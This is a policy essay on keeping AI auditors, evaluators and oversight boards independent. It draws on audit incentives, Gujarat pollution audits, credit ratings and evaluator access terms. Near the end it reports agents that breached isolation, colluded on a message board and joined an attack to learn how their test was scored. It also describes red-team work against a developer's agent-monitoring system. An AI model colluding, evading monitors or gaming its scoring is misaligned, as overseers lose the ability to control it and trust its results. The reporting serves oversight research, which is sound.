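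The ruling is about the president's powers under the federal Constitution, so it does not stop a state from protecting its own officials from dismissal. Illinois could appoint an AI regulator for a fixed term and forbid its governor to remove them without cause, if the state's constitution allows it. A federal body that only tests models and publishes the results might also fall outside the ruling, though the Court has not settled this.

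### Dismissed over a number

Governments can also put pressure on bodies that only measure. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth in July and cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. Hours later President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and called the figures "rigged" without offering evidence. The bureau regularly revises its estimates as late survey replies come in, and the commissioner does not calculate the figures. The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer for a four-year term, but the law allowed the president to end it early.

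The dismissal does not seem to have changed the numbers. A month later, under an acting commissioner, the bureau published another weak report, showing that the country had lost jobs in June. Its staff follow established methods and publish on dates announced well in advance, so anyone who altered or withheld a figure would need many people's cooperation and would probably be noticed. AI testing has few settled methods and no fixed publication dates, so a new head could do more damage there.

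### The American AI testing centre

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, took over in February 2024 and left a year later, soon after Trump returned to office. In June 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has always been part of the department and tests models through voluntary agreements with developers.

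In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, with which the Pentagon had been fighting. A Commerce official instead told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department chose someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining.

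Chris Fall resigned as head of the centre in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official as saying that his appointment was always temporary. Arvind Raman, head of the standards institute to which the centre belongs, became acting director, the third person in charge in about three months. Economists treat high turnover at central banks as a sign of political control, though three months is too short a period to prove much.

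The centre also published less. In May the department removed details of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website. In June the administration told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while officials carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern is a reasonable reason to withhold a detailed report on what a model can do, which might help an attacker, but a weaker reason to withhold a summary or a finding that a model's safeguards work badly.

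Members of both parties objected. In *CAISI Letter*, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible, partly because its reports had exposed security flaws in Chinese models. In August, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Secretary to explain the changes of leadership and the halt in reports. Khanna's letter also cites an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that the centre and its British counterpart published in July, so the halt was not complete.

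By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, said that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also said critics fear that the centre's findings "could be altered or muted" to please the industry.

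The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned a report on the risks and would ensure continued American leadership.

Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, both of which it needs. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer found that the centre had little influence when the administration restricted two of Anthropic's models, even though it seems to have tested at least one of them. The British institute shows that closeness to power can be useful. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and developers' reports on their new models still list weaknesses that the institute found.

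The British case doesn't settle the matter, which depends on whether the White House only receives the centre's findings or also decides which ones the public may see. Closer ties are not the only danger, since the administration had already stopped publication in June, months before the new reporting arrangement. The centre was vulnerable from the start because no law defined its duties.

A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's current role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. *Slaughter* leaves it unclear whether Congress could also protect the director of such a body from dismissal. A legal duty to publish test results by a fixed date might do more for the centre's independence, because a new director would have to break the law to withhold them.

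### Boards that companies make for themselves

Developers have also created bodies to restrain themselves, much as Meta created its Oversight Board to review decisions about posts. The nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI in November 2023 had more formal protection than most regulators have had. It chose its own members and could dismiss the chief executive, and investors had no vote on either decision.

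On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he was "not consistently candid" with it (Caputo 2024, *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*). More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had left the board. Nobody had the legal power to remove them, but the board could not run the company without staff, so the staff could force it to give way. A government could not so easily force out a central bank governor, because the bank's economists are unlikely to resign together and join the finance ministry.

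Caputo found similar weaknesses below the board. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed dangerous capabilities and advised the leadership, but the chief executive appointed its members after consulting the board, and they had no protection from dismissal. The board relied on this group for information it needed to restrain the chief executive. Caputo suggests that the board should approve the group's members, and that the company should protect them from removal and fund them independently of its growth. These changes would be fairly easy to make, although the board would still have to withstand the kind of pressure that defeated it in 2023.

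Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its nonprofit can appoint and remove every director of the business, but nearly the same people sat on both boards at the start. A director who sits on both is unlikely to vote to remove herself from the business's board over a release she approved there.

Anthropic, by contrast, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects some of the company's directors. The share it can elect has grown in stages towards a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. The table compares the trust, as Anthropic described it in 2023, with OpenAI's board at the time of the dismissal.

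| | OpenAI's board, November 2023 | Anthropic's trust, as described in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members | The board itself | The trustees, for one-year terms |
| Who can remove them | The board itself | The trustees, by not re-electing them |
| What it controls | The chief executive's job | Seats on the company's board, eventually a majority |
| Who can change its powers | The board itself | Among others, a large supermajority of shareholders, without the trustees' consent |

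Because terms last only one year, a trustee who annoys the others could be gone within months, although the company's managers cannot dismiss her. The trust chooses directors and leaves them to decide whether to release AI models. This indirect role probably makes a sudden confrontation like OpenAI's less likely, but a warning from the trust might also take longer to have an effect.

The weakest point of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is that shareholders can change it. Anthropic has explained that it wanted a way to correct the experiment if it went wrong, and that the supermajority needed for a change rises as the trust gains power. But shareholders are most likely to want a change when the directors it appointed are costing them money, which may be when the trust is doing its job.

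Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. The listing changed who owns the company but not, by itself, who chooses the trustees. If the supermajority rule still applies, it may now be harder to use, because thousands of scattered shareholders are less easy to organise than a few large investors. They would also have to act in public, since listed companies must disclose shareholder votes and changes to their charters. But many of the new owners bought their shares for profit and have no attachment to the trust. OpenAI's employees defeated its board by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's employees can now see from the daily share price how much a delayed release has cost them.

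## Who chooses and pays the monitor

Under the *developer-pays model*, an AI developer chooses and pays the outside auditor that checks it. If the developer dislikes the auditor's report, it can hire another firm when the contract ends. The auditor's desire for next year's fee can therefore affect its findings, even if nobody offers a bribe.

### The price of an unwelcome report

Suppose an audit firm earns a margin of $1 million a year from a developer. While the developer is satisfied, there is a 90% chance each year that it will renew the contract. The firm has a discount factor of 0.9, which means that it values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. Each further year of the contract is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 times as much as the year before, and the whole contract is worth

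1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ $5.3 million

If an adverse report lowers the chance of renewal to 50% a year, each year is worth 0.45 times as much as the year before, and the contract's value falls to 1 / (1 − 0.45), or about $1.8 million. An honest report therefore costs the auditor $3.4 million, even though the developer made no threat and broke no rule. If the chance of renewal fell for only one year, the loss would still be about $1.9 million.

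Illinois bars an auditor's pay from depending on its findings, but that rule would not help here. The auditor gets its $1 million this year whatever it reports, and its findings affect only whether the developer hires it again.

If an outsider assigns auditors without regard to their findings, auditors lose nothing by being honest, even if the outsider replaces them often. An auditor with a 50% chance of keeping its assignment each year has a contract worth only $1.8 million, but reporting honestly doesn't lower that chance.

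A company that rents out an AI monitor is in the same position as the audit firm. If its model raises too many alarms, the developer may switch suppliers, so the company has a reason to make the next version raise fewer.

Few auditors would consciously make this calculation. The psychologist Max Bazerman and his colleagues argue that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try. If so, hiring honest people is not enough, and changing the incentives might not be either.

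### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court set up yearly audits for plants that could pollute heavily. The auditor visits each plant in three seasons, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, but the court added some safeguards. Auditors must renew their certification every two years, can lose it for false reports, and cannot audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

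Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all considered pollution audit reports unreliable. Plants that disclosed their audit fees paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while proper testing at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

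The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment that covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for new rules, which applied to the audits of 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the tests and leave a modest profit.
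- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits *back-checks*.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

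Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants under the old rules. The regulator never saw these results. Their auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking unusually clean.

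| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules simultaneously, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore can't be explained by more honest firms joining the scheme. It also suggests that people can be fairly impartial once their income no longer depends on the client.

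Pollution was also lower at plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

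The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants were the ones that cleaned up. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. Plants responded to honest audits where they expected someone to act on them. An honest audit of an AI developer may change little if nobody will delay a release because of it.

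The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. There were too few plants to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them would work alone. A central fund would achieve little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. Without back-checks, auditors could accept higher pay and report no more accurately.

The study has weaker evidence on two of the parts. At plants under the new rules, reported pollution fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, provided nothing else changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a recent back-check at one, perhaps because they realised it could happen again. The study has no comparable evidence for random assignment alone,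 the part AI reformers most want to copy.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the scheme cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, based mostly on uncertain figures for the harm from pollution. They also warn that two years is a short time, and that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

Gujarat adopted much of the package. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator issued new guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment, and a press release from the same research network, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, adds that someone must double-check the auditors' work. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* also mentions a predetermined fee. (The researchers belong to J-PAL, and 3ie helped fund the experiment, so both organisations have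 an interest in its success.)

AI evaluators could copy the back-checks quite cheaply by having another team repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of a model. Deciding what counts as accurate is harder. Two chemists who test the same water should get nearly the same number, but two competent teams that try to make a model produce dangerous instructions may get different results because one was more inventive. A bonus for agreeing with the back-check could discourage the inventive team from reporting what it found. It would be safer to pay for accuracy only on tests with a fixed procedure, and to use back-checks elsewhere to look for evaluators who keep missing serious problems.

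### What happened when borrowers paid for their ratings

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a company or government is to repay its debts. They used to sell their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s the large American agencies began charging the borrowers instead, possibly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares two rating agencies that switched to charging borrowers at different times. Moody's was already charging borrowers in the early 1970s, while Standard & Poor's charged investors for corporate bond ratings until 1974. During that period, Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds where the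 agency had more to gain from pleasing the borrower, such as those with larger expected fees.

This was not a randomised experiment, and Standard & Poor's might have changed its methods for other reasons. But Moody's ratings of the same bonds help rule out the explanation that borrowers had simply become safer. Later studies, which Duflo and colleagues summarise, support the same conclusion. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors and found that their ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that within a single agency, the internal surveillance team judged complicated debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business side.

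Competition between rating agencies does not necessarily make their ratings more accurate. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied Fitch's growth from the 1990s into a serious rival to the two older agencies. In industries where Fitch gained more of the market, the older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. A likely reason is that borrowers who disliked their ratings could take their business to Fitch. Bae, Kang and Wang later argued that other differences between industries explained the pattern.

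The dispute matters for AI because some supporters of private oversight rely on competition to keep it good. AI Frontiers describes the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's idea of "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators licensed by the government. Supporters expect verifiers to set better technical standards than an agency could, because they are closer to the technology and must compete. Competition probably does make them faster and cheaper. Whether it makes them stricter depends on what the customer wants, and a developer in a hurry may want a quick pass. Hadfield's version addresses this by having the government hold the private regulators to safety outcomes. But the government would have to measure those outcomes, which is hard when the worst ones are rare.

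### When a good name is enough

Rating agencies and auditors have long argued that their reputation keeps them honest, since nobody would pay for an opinion that nobody believes. This argument has some force, especially for a firm with many clients. Suppose the audit firm in the earlier example has 20 similar clients, worth about $105 million in total, and would lose all of them if anyone discovered it had softened a report. Softening one report saves it $3.4 million, so doing so is profitable only if the chance of discovery is below about 3%. With six clients the threshold is 11%, and with one it is 65%.

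An auditor with many clients has much more reason to protect its reputation than an auditor with few. But the accord that now governs American AI auditing has only six signatories, and a specialist evaluator may work for one or two of them.

Even a large monitor can be too dependent on one client. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest audit firms, had thousands of clients when it approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company whose collapse in 2001 revealed a huge fraud. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses the case as a warning about financial dependence. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, which was a tiny part of the firm's income but a large part of the revenue brought in by the Houston partners, who made the decisions. Keeping Enron happy mostly benefited that one office, but the whole firm lost its reputation.

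The calculation also assumes that clients want an honest auditor. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this even in Gujarat, where auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But many plants wanted to pass, and a reputation for leniency attracted them. Duflo and colleagues think reputation works better in markets with few auditors, but they add that American experience shows having few auditors isn't enough without a regulator.

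Reputation will probably discipline AI evaluators quite well on faults that the public can find. If an evaluator calls a chatbot's safeguards strong and teenagers get around them the next day, everyone will know. Reputation will work much less well for models that a developer uses only internally, or for dangers that appear once in a thousand deployments. Customers could strengthen its effect by refusing to buy models that a strict auditor hasn't approved, but they would have to know which auditors are strict.

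### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's current term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive everyone's reports and make sure that problems are fixed.

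The companies set dates for these steps on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that each company will "hire an external auditor" by 31 December, so each selects its own. Each company must also publish a plan for its internal controls by that day, but it has until 31 January to put minimum standards for them in place. A company therefore has a say in both who the auditor is and what the auditor will check, and it may choose the auditor before it has settled what will be checked.

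Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then approve them, or agree to examine so little that a favourable report means almost nothing. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that proper rules would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones, which seems to have happened in Gujarat. Both writers work for firms that sell such audits and might gain from stricter entry requirements, but they are right that these rules are missing.

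The accord has no penalty for a company that fails to comply. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". Under other laws, a listed company that falsely told its shareholders it had an independent auditor might face a lawsuit, but a company with a very lenient auditor could make the same claim truthfully. The administration could also punish a company informally, for example by withholding contracts, but it might overlook failures by companies it favors.

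The signatories disagree about how much they have achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", whereas the Trump adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows that laws may follow. For now, the accord is better than having no outside check, because the companies have publicly promised one and people will notice if it doesn't happen. But it has roughly the structure of the old Gujarat system with fewer safeguards, and the Gujarat plants at least faced closure if they submitted no audit.

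There may also be few auditors to choose from. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with the consultancy Accenture to create a full-service evaluation practice. This will add evaluators to a field that badly needs them. But if Anthropic hired that practice as its auditor, it would be paying a firm whose evaluation business it had helped build.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

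Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Other industries already use several. Each removes the developer's power to decide whether to renew the auditor's contract, but leaves someone able to influence the auditor.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who can still apply pressure |
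|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | Developer | Developer | Developer, by not renewing |
| Compulsory pooled fund | The fund | All developers | Whoever sets the levy and decides which verifiers are eligible |
| Review ordered by a regulator | Regulator, or developer with its approval | Developer | Regulator |
| User fees | Nobody, because agency staff do the work | Developers | Legislators and industry, when the fees come up for renewal |
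| Irrevocable trust | Developer at first, then the body itself | Developer, in advance | Developer, when the money runs low |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors | Donors |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Insurers, and whoever sets the limits of liability |

A pooled fund is closest to what worked in Gujarat. Under Koivula and Tlaie's proposal, each company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. If six companies each paid the lowest amount, the fund would have $60 million a year, six times what Congress gives the American testing centre. Assessors would rotate regularly and have a protected way to report interference.

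These contributions would be voluntary, so a company that received a damaging report could stop paying. An industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would also get the fund started, which might give its members some influence over the rules. A compulsory levy would prevent companies from withdrawing their funding. Congress funds the American board that oversees auditors this way, through a fee on listed companies and brokers. Pressure can then come from whoever has the power to change the fee. For the audit board, the Securities and Exchange Commission has that power because it approves the budget.

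Random assignment is harder with six developers than with hundreds of similar textile plants. Few evaluators can test a frontier model, and some of them will have conflicts of interest involving particular companies. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where such learning is costly. A single three-year term that the developer cannot extend or cut short would give an evaluator time to learn, and the evaluator would not have to worry about renewal.

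Regulators can also order a review when they have a particular concern. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can require a bank to be reviewed by a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The bank pays, but the regulator either approves the firm or appoints one itself. A firm that wants more of this work has to please the regulator, which could make it too harsh, or too willing to confirm what the regulator already suspects. Many of these firms also sell other services to banks, so they still have some incentive to please the banks. And a regulator can avoid embarrassing findings about a national champion by not ordering a review.

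The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on its own staff, not outside checkers, to decide whether to approve a drug. Drug companies have paid it fees since 1992, now more than $4 million for a typical application with clinical data. A company pays the same if the FDA refuses approval, and it cannot take its application to a competing agency. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, after the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry, and many of these goals are deadlines. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, co-editor of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. If Carpenter and his colleagues were right, the industry had gained influence over how long reviewers could examine a drug, which may be nearly as useful as influence over their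 conclusions. AI developers, for whom a week can be worth $50 million, would surely ask for deadlines too.

Meta tried to give up control of its Oversight Board's funding in advance. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust when it created the board, and it promised another $150 million in 2022. It cannot take this money back if it dislikes a ruling. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two of the board's members, recommends the same protection for bodies that oversee AI. Yoshino and Lemos write that the board has issued more than 200 decisions, and Meta has to obey its rulings on whether individual posts stay up. The board has also made more than 300 recommendations, which Meta may refuse. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of them at least in part.

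An irrevocable gift protects a body only until it has spent the money. A body with $120 million that spends $40 million a year is secure at first, but by the third year it is waiting for its creator to decide whether to give more. It would need $1 billion to spend $40 million a year indefinitely, at 4% of its capital. That is a large sum for a charity, but the developer in the earlier example would lose as much from a 20-week delay, so a developer that is serious about independence could afford it.

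Meta had control over its Oversight Board through money, and it also decides what the board may rule on. When Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, the board later criticised how it had made the change but could not reverse it. An AI developer could likewise fund an oversight body generously and let it rule on everything except model releases.

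Philanthropy lets evaluators work without developers' money, and METR shows that respected organisations can be funded this way. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support a whole industry of assessors. A few donors also have financial interests of their own. Jaan Tallinn, one of the best-known donors to AI safety research, was an early investor in Anthropic. There is no reason to think he has used his donations to protect that investment, and he has criticised AI companies, including Anthropic, for years. But an evaluator that depends on a few donors should disclose those donors' financial interests.

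AI Frontiers instead proposes compulsory liability insurance for the harm that developers' models cause. Insurers would then risk their own money on their assessments of the models. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would lose money if it underestimated the risk. Koivula and Tlaie describe a precedent from Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars, medical devices and much else.

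An insurer checks more carefully when it could lose more. Suppose a $20 million evaluation would halve the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. If the insurer would have to pay $10 billion after a disaster, the evaluation saves it $50 million a year on average, so it will want the evaluation. If the policy is capped at $1 billion, the evaluation saves it only $5 million a year, so it won't. If the disaster would cause $1 trillion of damage, the evaluation would save society $5 billion a year on average under either policy, but the insurer has no reason to count losses it won't have to pay.

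Boilers also explode one at a time and often enough for insurers to learn from their records. AI has no such record for its worst risks, and a single flaw could cause claims against many policies at once. Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks altogether, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle the question quickly. A legislature could make cover compulsory and have the government act as insurer of last resort above a certain amount, as the United States in effect does for nuclear power. It would have to decide how much of the risk to leave with the insurers, and every developer would have a reason to lobby for a small share.

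## Access to evidence and the right to publish

An evaluator who has no obligations to a developer still has to ask it for access to the model, documents and staff. A protected job and a secure budget don't help much if the developer can refuse, or can decide afterwards what the evaluator may publish.

Suppose a developer's coding agents try to evade monitoring in 1% of their work sessions. An evaluator who reads 300 sessions chosen at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. If the developer chooses the sessions, the evaluator could read 3,000 and see none. This can happen even if nobody intends to deceive, because staff may pick sessions that are easy to explain or contain no customer data.

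### Where a developer can say no

An evaluation passes through eight steps, and the developer may have a veto at each of them.

| Step | The developer's veto | What outsiders may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Ruling a topic out of scope | Any problem outside the agreed question |
| Access to the model | Offering only the finished version, or only its answers | Problems that appeared during training |
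| Access to documents and staff | Picking the records and the people | Whatever it did not pick |
| Running the tests | Limiting time, computing power or permitted methods | Rare faults and late leads |
| Drafting | Asking for changes from an evaluator who hopes to return | Blunt wording |
| Redaction | Striking out passages as confidential | The evidence behind a conclusion |
| Publication | Delaying or blocking the report | Everything |
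| Escalation | Keeping a warning among its own managers | The chance for a board or regulator to act |

When a developer vetoes a question early in an investigation, readers are less likely to notice than when it redacts the report, because a redaction is visible. A rule that only limits redaction may therefore lead developers to narrow the scope of the investigation instead.

### How much access is enough

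*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, AL1, evaluators can question the model and read its answers but learn little about how the developer built it. AL2 adds substantial information and a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. AL3 gives comprehensive information and full access, including permission to retrain the model for testing. The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and AL3 for models with a large gain in capabilities, or when a release depends on the result.

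Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous capability, but it also gives them more to leak. Even a model's word probabilities can help a skilled outsider work out its size and design. How long evaluators have access also matters. Apollo Research and Britain's testing institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

Evaluators can also get access too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it would like to do embedded evaluations itself, but the attack did happen during internal testing.

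The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has tried to set a minimum with a standard called AEF-1. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises its conditions. Evaluators must at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally they can also examine its internals. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results, and be open about how they worked. Kalkar and colleagues add that, under the same guidance, nobody should evaluate a company in which they or their close family own shares. AEF-1 does not specify which kind of access is sufficient for which question, so a developer and an evaluator can both accept the standard and still disagree about what it requires.

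### Designing a test and being able to run it

Adan and colleagues examine what happens when evaluators control some of these conditions but not others. Their framework, PAAI (Power, Access, Adequacy, Independence), separates two kinds of power. *Design authority* is control over what to test, how to test it and what goes in the findings. *Infrastructure authority* is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. An evaluator with only design authority has to stop if whoever controls the infrastructure withdraws it.

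The researchers applied the framework to 12 evaluation projects concerning Africa from November 2022 to December 2025, chosen from more than 200 candidates. Three of them classified every project separately and then settled their disagreements. In Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, African teams designed the tests but depended on infrastructure that others controlled, and all three projects had only partial independence. No project with authority over design but not infrastructure did better. The two projects that reached high independence had authority over both. Sunbird AI in Uganda paid for computing with a foundation grant, and SAfriSenti in South Africa used its universities' hardware and some cloud services without any outside funding.

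This is partly true by definition, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for statistics, and two of them ran no models at all. The researchers' decision to treat a grant as something the evaluator controls also affects the result. They reason that the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the project, but an evaluator that wants a second grant may still worry about what the funder thinks.

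A shortage of money in Africa could explain the pattern, so the researchers also looked at three joint tests by government AI institutes, most of them from rich countries. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. In 2025 Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of the tests. The same is true of Canada, so national income cannot be the whole explanation. In the 2025 test of AI agents, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili, but the scoring tools belonged to the lead institutes.

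METR's investigation at OpenAI had a similar weakness. METR decided how to analyse the evidence, but the AI agents that did much of the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model made by the company under investigation. OpenAI's safety filters interfered with the work at first. The company generously let METR use the model without them and raised METR's usage limit tenfold over the three visits, but METR could not have required it to do either.

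### Two visits in 2026

In an *embedded assessment*, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's staff, systems and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. METR employee David Rein spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access, and its staff answered his questions.

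METR (2026) reported that Rein found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published risk report on its model. Rein thought the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misbehaving model within days or weeks, but not all of them. Anthropic received his 26-page report, and some of his colleagues at METR received a redacted version. The public got a short announcement in March and more detailed findings in May, as part of a wider report.

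The second visit was for a three-person investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. OpenAI first gave the team about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. The team noted in its drafts that the evidence was incomplete, and OpenAI invited it back twice in August, for six days in total. The company eventually supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search. To check whether this set was complete, the team drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other evaluators who cannot collect evidence themselves could use the same check.

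The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the software scored their test.

But the team could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from accessing. The team also could not fetch data directly from OpenAI's systems. The agreement listed seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its planned fixes were adequate or how the behaviour had arisen in training. The report is therefore good evidence about the agents but provides little evidence about how well OpenAI manages them.

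OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The private version of the report contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. It also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. These terms would have let a less cooperative company hide something important, though none of this shows that OpenAI did.

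METR and Redwood returned to OpenAI for a longer exercise, announced in October. Two people spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring of its own agents, and they too found new vulnerabilities.

### Promises, and a dispute over publishing

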